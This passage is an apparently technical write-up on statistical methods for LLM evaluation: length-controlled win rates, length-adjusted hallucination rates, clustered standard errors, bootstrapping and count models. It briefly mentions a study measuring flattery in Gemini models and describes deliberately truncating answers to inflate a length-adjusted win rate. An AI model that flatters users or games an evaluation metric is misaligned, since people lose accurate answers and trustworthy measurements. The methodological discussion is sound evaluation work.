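P(win) = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(D ÷ s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ )

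where logistic(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). The first term is the difference in quality between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second, D is the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The third allows for some instructions being harder than others, with γₓ as the difficulty of instruction x. Dubois and colleagues estimate these quantities from the judge's verdicts, set the length term to zero, and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

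For example, suppose the two models are equally good and φ is 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 68% of the time. An answer three standard deviations longer wins only 73% of the time, because tanh flattens out. Setting the length term to zero makes both win rates 50%.

Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its adjusted win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment had much less effect for Claude 2.1, narrowing the gap between its concise and verbose answers from 15.2 points to 12.1. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because a verbose answer can contain more useful information. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also reports that changing only the requested length raised an adjusted win rate from 23% to 29%.

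Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of length, and the other averages the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter ones.

| Score | Correlation with human rankings | Variation across concise and verbose prompts | Points gained by truncating bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
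| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Two length bands | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column comes from a deliberate attack. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a plain regression raised it to 25.9% because the losing answers were also the short ones, so the losses were counted as an effect of length. Penalising large values of φ brought the figure down to 12.2%. Summaries could produce the same problem by accident. If a prompt produced short, garbled text for hard documents, a regression could treat the garbling as an effect of length and remove it.

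### Adjusting an error rate instead of a preference

Length control is easier to justify for preferences than for hallucination rates. The AlpacaEval judge tends to favour long answers, and the regression is meant to remove that bias. With hallucinations, part of the length effect may be real, because later claims in a summary are often less reliable, and people still read those errors after the rate is adjusted for length.

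A preference also compares two texts, so a length difference of zero is a natural reference point. An error rate has no such reference point because it is measured on one set of summaries. The researcher therefore has to choose the length at which to compare two conditions, and the result can depend on that choice, as with any controlled direct effect.

For individual claims, a suitable model is

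log odds of an error = a + b × C + c × L + d × C × L

where C is 0 for the ordinary condition and 1 for the new one, and L is the length of the summary. The intervention's effect on the log odds is then b + d × L. Leaving out the last term assumes that length has the same effect with and without the intervention. A straight line fitted to error rates can have this last term too, but it can also predict rates below zero or above 100%.

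### A reversal after length adjustment

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, adjusted faithfulness scores using a regression on the logarithm of answer length, and the ranking of their prompts reversed. They tested answers to questions rather than summaries. For each of 50 questions, the model received the same retrieved passages under three prompts, which asked for one short sentence, an answer based on the passages, or a detailed answer with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 split each answer into claims and calculated the share that the passages supported.

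| Prompt | Average tokens | Faithfulness | Correlation with length | Adjusted faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | −0.062 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | −0.064 | 0.791 |
| Verbose | 249 | 0.644 | −0.459 | 0.824 |

The verbose prompt moves from last place to first. Levy and colleagues conclude that the concise prompt had an advantage only because shorter answers have fewer claims to verify, and that verbose answers make more supported claims for the amount they attempt.

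The explanation doesn't work for a proportion. If every claim has an 80% chance of being supported, the expected score is 0.8 whether an answer has two claims or twenty. Length can lower the score only if the additional claims in long answers are less likely to be supported. The verbose answers are six times as long, so they surely contain more supported claims in total, but a smaller share of their claims is supported.

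The adjustment also depends on a length effect that is barely visible in the short answers. Levy and colleagues fitted a second regression, with separate terms for the prompts and question sets, and found that faithfulness falls by 0.00126 per token. The verbose answers are 209 tokens longer than the concise ones, so this slope predicts a fall of 0.263. The actual fall was 0.179, so the verbose prompt would score 0.084 higher at equal length.

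But length and faithfulness are clearly related only among the verbose answers. The weak correlations for the other two prompts don't rule out an effect of length, because short answers may vary too little in length to show one. If the concise answers' lengths had a standard deviation of 15 tokens and their scores one of 0.3, a correlation of −0.062 would correspond to a slope of −0.00124 per token, almost the same as the fitted one. With 50 answers per prompt, that slope fits the data about as well as a slope of zero.

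The assumption decides which prompt does better.

| Comparison | Concise | Verbose |
|---|---|---|
| At their actual lengths | 0.823 | 0.644 |
| Both at 40 tokens, fitted slope | 0.823 | 0.907 |
| Both at 249 tokens, fitted slope | 0.560 | 0.644 |
| Both at 249 tokens, no length effect for the concise prompt | 0.823 | 0.644 |

Every row below the first relies on extrapolation. The concise prompt asks for one short sentence, so it is unlikely to have produced anything near 249 tokens. Even if the slope is the same for all three prompts, its estimate is uncertain. The verbose prompt comes out ahead only if faithfulness falls by more than 0.00086 per token (0.179 ÷ 209). The estimated fall of 0.00126 per token has a standard error of 0.00033, so it is only 1.2 standard errors above that threshold.

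The prompts also differ in more than length. A request for supporting facts encourages the model to elaborate, and some questions leave little to elaborate on. The verbose prompt did worst on SQuAD v2, with a faithfulness of 0.539. The reference answers in that dataset are short phrases from a passage, and Levy and colleagues suggest that the long answers contained unsupported elaboration. That effect would come from the task and the wording as well as from length.

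In another comparison in the same paper, the concise answers scored lower. Answers to a prompt asking for one concise sentence scored 0.613, while answers to a prompt telling the model to cite a passage for every claim, and to admit when the passages were insufficient, scored 0.774 on the same questions. The paper describes the cited answers as verbose and attributes their higher score to having more claims, but it attributes the concise answers' higher score in the length test to having fewer.

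Adjusting for length reduced the citation prompt's lead from 0.161 to 0.109. If its answers were longer and length lowered faithfulness, the adjustment should have increased the lead. So in this sample, longer answers must have tended to score higher, and the slope from the length test does not apply even to other prompts in the same study. The reversal is weak evidence that verbose answers are better grounded. A stronger test would use each wording with requested lengths of 60 and 250 tokens, so that length and wording vary separately.

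### Checking an adjustment

The simplest check is whether length changed enough to matter. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026), disabling parts of two models to improve their factual answers changed average length by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Adjusting for length can hardly change the result when the difference is that small. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) recommends treating length as a separate aspect of a summary's quality. Publishing the lengths also lets readers make this check themselves.

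If the lengths differ, the researcher should plot both distributions and report how many summaries in each condition fall within the range the two share. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this overlap. One of the paper's models wrote 1,883 more characters per answer after training, and its adjusted win rate looked suspiciously high compared with its results on another test. If few or none of its answers were as short as the baseline's, the regression had almost no data for predicting how short ones would fare.

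Estimating the length effect separately for each condition shows whether a single slope is reasonable. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives such slopes for news summaries rated from 1 to 7. A model trained with human feedback on Reddit posts averaged 175 characters and a rating of 5.25, and its rating rose by 0.87 per 100 characters. A model fine-tuned on news summaries averaged 300 characters and a rating of 5.40, and its rating rose by only 0.37 per 100 characters. With these slopes, the feedback model's predicted rating is 0.31 higher than the news model's at 175 characters and 0.94 higher at 300. The estimate at 175 is more credible because the news model's lengths had a standard deviation of 103 characters, so many of its summaries were probably around that length. The feedback model's lengths had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, which puts 300 more than four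 standard deviations above its average.

Slopes can also differ in tests of accuracy. Chakrabarti modelled how the chance that a claim is unsupported changes with its position in a long answer. The estimated rate rose from 63% at the start to 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11% to 28% for the largest. The gap between them shrank from 52 percentage points to 44, so no single difference describes the whole answer.

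Finally, the researcher can report the effect under several adjustments. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* gives results for all pairs, for pairs of similar length and for a regression with a length term. It also calculates how much of each effect survives the regression:

share retained = effect with the length term ÷ effect without it

After adjusting for length, more than 90% of the two main effects remained, as did 73% of the effect on rated importance. In the test by Levy and colleagues, the retained share of the concise prompt's lead over the verbose one would be −61%, because the lead changed from 0.179 to −0.110. A share that far from 100% means that the result depends on the length model, so a reader needs to see how well the data support that model.

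When the adjustments disagree, collecting more summaries is usually better than refining the regression. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting for shorter or longer answers if the models' usual answer lengths don't overlap. With 100 documents, two conditions and three requested lengths, the researcher would collect 600 summaries and could measure the error rate at each length instead of extrapolating.

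## Uncertainty when the number of claims varies

A hallucination rate is an estimate, and a different set of documents would give a somewhat different one. Treating every claim as an independent observation makes the estimate's margin of error too small, because claims in the same summary tend to be right or wrong together. The total number of claims also varies with the documents, and the intervention may change it.

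### How much information the claims carry

Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of 20 claims each, and 5% of the 2,000 claims are unsupported. If the claims were independent, the standard error would be √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000), or 0.49 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 4.0% to 6.0%.

Now let ρ be the correlation between errors in two claims from the same summary, and m the number of claims per summary. Clustering multiplies the variance of the rate by the design effect:

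design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

When ρ is 0.2, a claim has a 24% chance of being unsupported if another claim in the same summary is unsupported, compared with 5% overall. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 2,000 claims are equivalent to about 417 independent ones. The standard error rises to 1.07 points and the interval widens to 2.9% to 7.1%. Longer summaries would barely help, because with the same ρ, 4,000 claims in 100 summaries of 40 claims would be equivalent to about 455 independent ones.

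The design effect can be far larger. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents answer 230 financial questions and checked each claim against the material the agent had retrieved and against outside evidence. With GPT-5.6 Sol running in the program Codex CLI, 17.2% of 10,626 claims were true but had no support in the retrieved material. In a summary, such claims would count as hallucinations. The published interval, 10.8% to 23.7%, implies a design effect of about 81, so the 10,626 claims gave about as much precision as 131 independent ones. That is fewer than the number of answers, which can happen when answers differ greatly in length. Unsupported claims often filled whole answers, with 7% of answers containing no supported claim.

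Claims that were both unsupported and false clustered much less. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in another program, Pi, the interval implies a design effect of about 1.9. A researcher therefore can't rely on a design effect from another study, or even from another kind of error in the same study.

Human judges create a second kind of grouping, because some are stricter than others and some prefer one system's style. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) simulated comparisons of equally good summarisers with a model fitted to real ratings of coherence and repetition. When the same three simulated judges rated all 100 documents, standard tests gave a significant difference in about 40% of trials instead of the intended 5%. They recommend either modelling the differences between judges or giving each group of judges its own block of documents and averaging within blocks.

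### The variance of a ratio

The design effect formula assumes that every summary has the same number of claims. When the number varies, the pooled per-claim rate is a ratio of two random totals. Let Sᵢ be the number of unsupported claims in summary i, Nᵢ the number of all its claims, K the number of summaries and R the rate, ΣSᵢ ÷ ΣNᵢ. The delta method, which approximates a ratio by a straight line near its expected value, gives

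variance of R ≈ ( var(S) − 2R × cov(S, N) + R² × var(N) ) ÷ ( K × (average N)² )

The expression in the first brackets is the variance of Sᵢ − R × Nᵢ, the number of errors in a summary beyond the number expected for its length at the overall rate. Suppose 100 summaries average 20 claims (variance 64) and one error (variance 4.8), with a covariance of 7. The expression then equals 4.8 − 0.7 + 0.16 = 4.26, and the standard error of the rate is 1.03 percentage points. Treating the number of claims as fixed would give 1.10 points. The correct figure is lower here because a long summary with many errors adds to both totals, so it moves the ratio less.

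Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, tested the delta method formula on simulated data with 1,000 groups of very different sizes. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.90 points. The formula gave 0.91, while treating the observations as independent gave 0.52.

Many statistics packages offer the same calculation as cluster-robust standard errors. *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (2021) proves that the two agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests with several questions about each passage. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

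### Resampling documents

To compare two prompts, a researcher needs to know the uncertainty in the difference between their hallucination rates. A paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by resampling the test documents many times.

1. For each document, record the number of claims and the number of unsupported claims in its summaries under both prompts.
2. Draw as many documents as there are in the test, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
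3. For every document drawn, take the records for both prompts together. If a document appears twice, count both records twice.
4. Add up the errors and claims for each prompt, then calculate the two rates and their difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Keeping the summaries of each document together matters because a document that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the other. Miller gives the formula

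SE of difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B )

If both rates have a standard error of 1.07 points, the standard error of their difference is 1.51 points when the correlation is zero and 1.07 points when it is 0.5. For pooled rates, this correlation is between each document's excess errors under the two prompts. Applying a design effect but ignoring the pairing would therefore make the interval too wide.

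Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but it is convenient for hallucination rates because one set of resamples gives intervals for the per-claim rate, the any-error rate and the number of claims. If the researcher also resamples the audit of the judge, the intervals can include the uncertainty from that audit.

The bootstrap fails when errors are very rare. If one prompt produced no errors, its rate would be zero in every resample, as if the true rate were known to be zero. When a kind of claim is rare, some resamples may contain no claims of that kind. *MisleadQA* (2026) treats the rate in such a resample as undefined and leaves that resample out of the interval.

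### Several summaries of each document

Researchers often run each prompt several times to average out the randomness in a model's output, but these repeats don't count as new documents. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a test of flattery in Gemini models, 8,830 responses came from 350 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.171, so the responses provided about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

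Repeats reduce only the part of the variance that comes from the model's randomness:

variance of an average score = ( variance between documents + variance between runs ÷ number of runs ) ÷ number of documents

In one of Miller's examples, the variance between runs is twice the variance between questions. Two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions.

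The simplest bootstrap keeps all runs of a document together. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the runs within each document, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes as more conservative.

If more documents are available, summarising new ones usually adds more information than summarising the old ones again. Suppose that in a test of 100 documents, the difference in hallucination rate between two prompts has a standard error of 1.07 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs a standard error of about 0.71, which takes about 225 documents.

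### When error rates depend on length

Biostatisticians call cluster size informative when the size of a group is related to the outcomes of its members. In dental studies, for example, people with unhealthy teeth may have fewer left to examine, so an average over all teeth differs from one that counts every patient equally. Similarly, when longer summaries have higher error rates, the error rate over all pooled claims differs from the average of the summaries' individual rates.

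*AgenticFinBench* includes a case where the choice reverses a ranking. It reports the share of claims that the retrieved material didn't support and that outside evidence refuted or couldn't confirm.

| Agent | All claims pooled | Average over questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Pi | 3.52% | 2.65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Codex CLI | 3.18% | 3.31% |

The gaps are small and may be due to chance, but they mean that GPT-5.6 Sol had higher rates in its longer answers and Claude Opus 5.5 had slightly lower rates in its longer answers.

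Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, work out when the choice between the two averages matters for a treatment effect. If groups keep the same size with and without treatment, both averages give the same difference in rates unless the effect depends on group size. Odds ratios can differ even if only the outcomes, not the effect, depend on group size. In their reanalysis of one trial, the odds ratio ranged from 1.38 (not statistically significant) to 1.83 (statistically significant), depending on which effect they estimated.

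*Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* states that there is no formal test for informative cluster size and suggests comparing the two averages directly. A bootstrap can give an interval for the difference between them.

### When the intervention changes the number of claims

In most of these trials, a hospital has the same patients whichever treatment it gives. A prompt, however, can change the number of claims in each summary, and therefore each document's weight in the pooled rate. Suppose that, with either prompt, 1% of claims are unsupported in summaries of 50 easy documents and 9% in summaries of 50 hard ones. The ordinary prompt produces 20 claims per document. The new prompt still produces 20 for each easy document but only five for each hard one.

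| Weighting | Ordinary prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim equally | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Every document equally | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Documents by their claims under the ordinary prompt | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The pooled rate nearly halves even though the rate for each document stays the same. Using the same document weights for both prompts removes this effect, but not the effect of changes in which facts the model states about each document. A bootstrap gives an interval for whichever difference the researcher chooses, so even a narrow interval around 2.4 points would not show that accuracy improved.

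Companies that run experiments on websites often run into this problem. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test at Microsoft that moved a block of links higher up the MSN home page. Clicks on the block rose by 74% and revenue went up, but the click rate (clicks divided by the number of times users saw the block) fell by 40% because views rose by 200%.

In another of their tests, links opened in a new tab, and the average loading time of the home page rose by 8.3%. Users no longer pressed the back button to return to the page, so there were 7.8% fewer page loads. The missing loads were mostly fast, because the browser had already stored the page, so the average could rise even if the remaining loads were no slower. Similarly, removing easy claims can raise a hallucination rate even if the remaining claims are no less accurate.

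Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting the numerator and denominator alongside the ratio. They also prefer averaging users' ratios over pooling the data, partly because the experimenter controls the number of users. Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem, since the misleading 40% fall was in an average of users' ratios.

*AgenticFinBench* shows how such a report might look for an AI system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered the same questions in two programs, DSH and Pi, which give the model different tools and instructions. The intervals come from resampling the questions 4,000 times.

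| Measure | DSH | Pi | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 81.9 | 126.8 | not reported |
| Unsupported and false claims | 0.61% | 0.62% | −0.20 to +0.20 |
| Answers with at least one such claim | 31.3% | 41.7% | +2.2 to +18.7 |
| Unsupported but true claims | 17.25% | 1.48% | −20.4 to −12.1 |

The rate of false claims hardly changes, but their number per answer rises from about 0.50 to 0.79 because the answers are longer. The rate of unsupported but true claims falls by more than 90%.

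### Count models and mixed-effects models

A regression can estimate the effect of a prompt while allowing for other differences, such as the type of document. One option is a Poisson model of the number of errors in each summary, with the number of claims as the exposure:

log(expected errors) = a + b × C + log(N)

Here C is 0 for the ordinary prompt and 1 for the new one, and e^b is the new prompt's error rate per claim divided by the ordinary prompt's. Fixing the coefficient of log(N) at 1 means that doubling the number of claims doubles the expected number of errors. Kimi K3's answers in *AgenticFinBench* roughly fit this assumption. When the answers are split into quarters by number of claims, the share of unconfirmed claims is between 3.6% and 4.6% in every quarter.

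The assumption fails when later claims are less reliable. In the earlier example, claims after the tenth are twice as likely to be wrong, so a summary of 25 claims has four times as many expected errors as one of 10. That corresponds to a coefficient of about 1.5. A researcher can estimate the coefficient instead of fixing it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) does this for answer length when modelling how many websites a model visits but fails to cite. The estimated effect of the prompt then compares summaries of equal length and has the selection problem described earlier.

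A Poisson model also assumes that the variance of the number of errors equals its mean. In the example used for the delta method, the mean is 1 and the variance is 4.8, so ordinary Poisson standard errors would be much too small. *A comparison of methods for the analysis of binomial proportion data* (2016) warns that such underestimates lead to false positives, and that the model allows more errors than there are opportunities to make them. Cluster-robust standard errors deal with the first problem, and the second matters little when errors are rare.

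A mixed-effects logistic model treats each claim separately and gives every document its own level of difficulty, u:

log odds of an error = a + b × C + u

The values of u follow a normal distribution. This version has no term for length, so it assumes that, given the document and prompt, a claim's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on how many other claims the summary makes. It also assumes difficulty is unrelated to the number of claims. A researcher can add a length term, and should usually let the prompt's effect vary between documents, as Steen and Markert do in their model of ratings.

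When larger groups have higher rates, the second assumption can distort the estimated average. In the simulation by Deng and colleagues, the true rate over all observations was 66.7%, but a simpler mixed-effects model that didn't use log odds estimated 54.7% because it gave small and large groups nearly equal weight. Reweighting its predictions by group size raised the estimate to 66.2%.

The logistic model's b also describes the change within a document, which can differ from the change in the pooled odds. Suppose a new prompt halves the odds of an error on two documents, one with a 1% error rate and the other with a 50% rate. If both have the same number of claims, the pooled error rate falls from 25.5% to 16.9%, and the pooled odds are multiplied by 0.59 instead of 0.5. The difference is small when errors are rare on every document.

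With either model, a researcher can calculate the predicted error rate for short, medium and long summaries under each prompt and compare it with the observed rate. If the predictions are too low for long summaries and too high for short ones, the model misestimates the effect of length, and its estimate for a prompt that changes length is unreliable.
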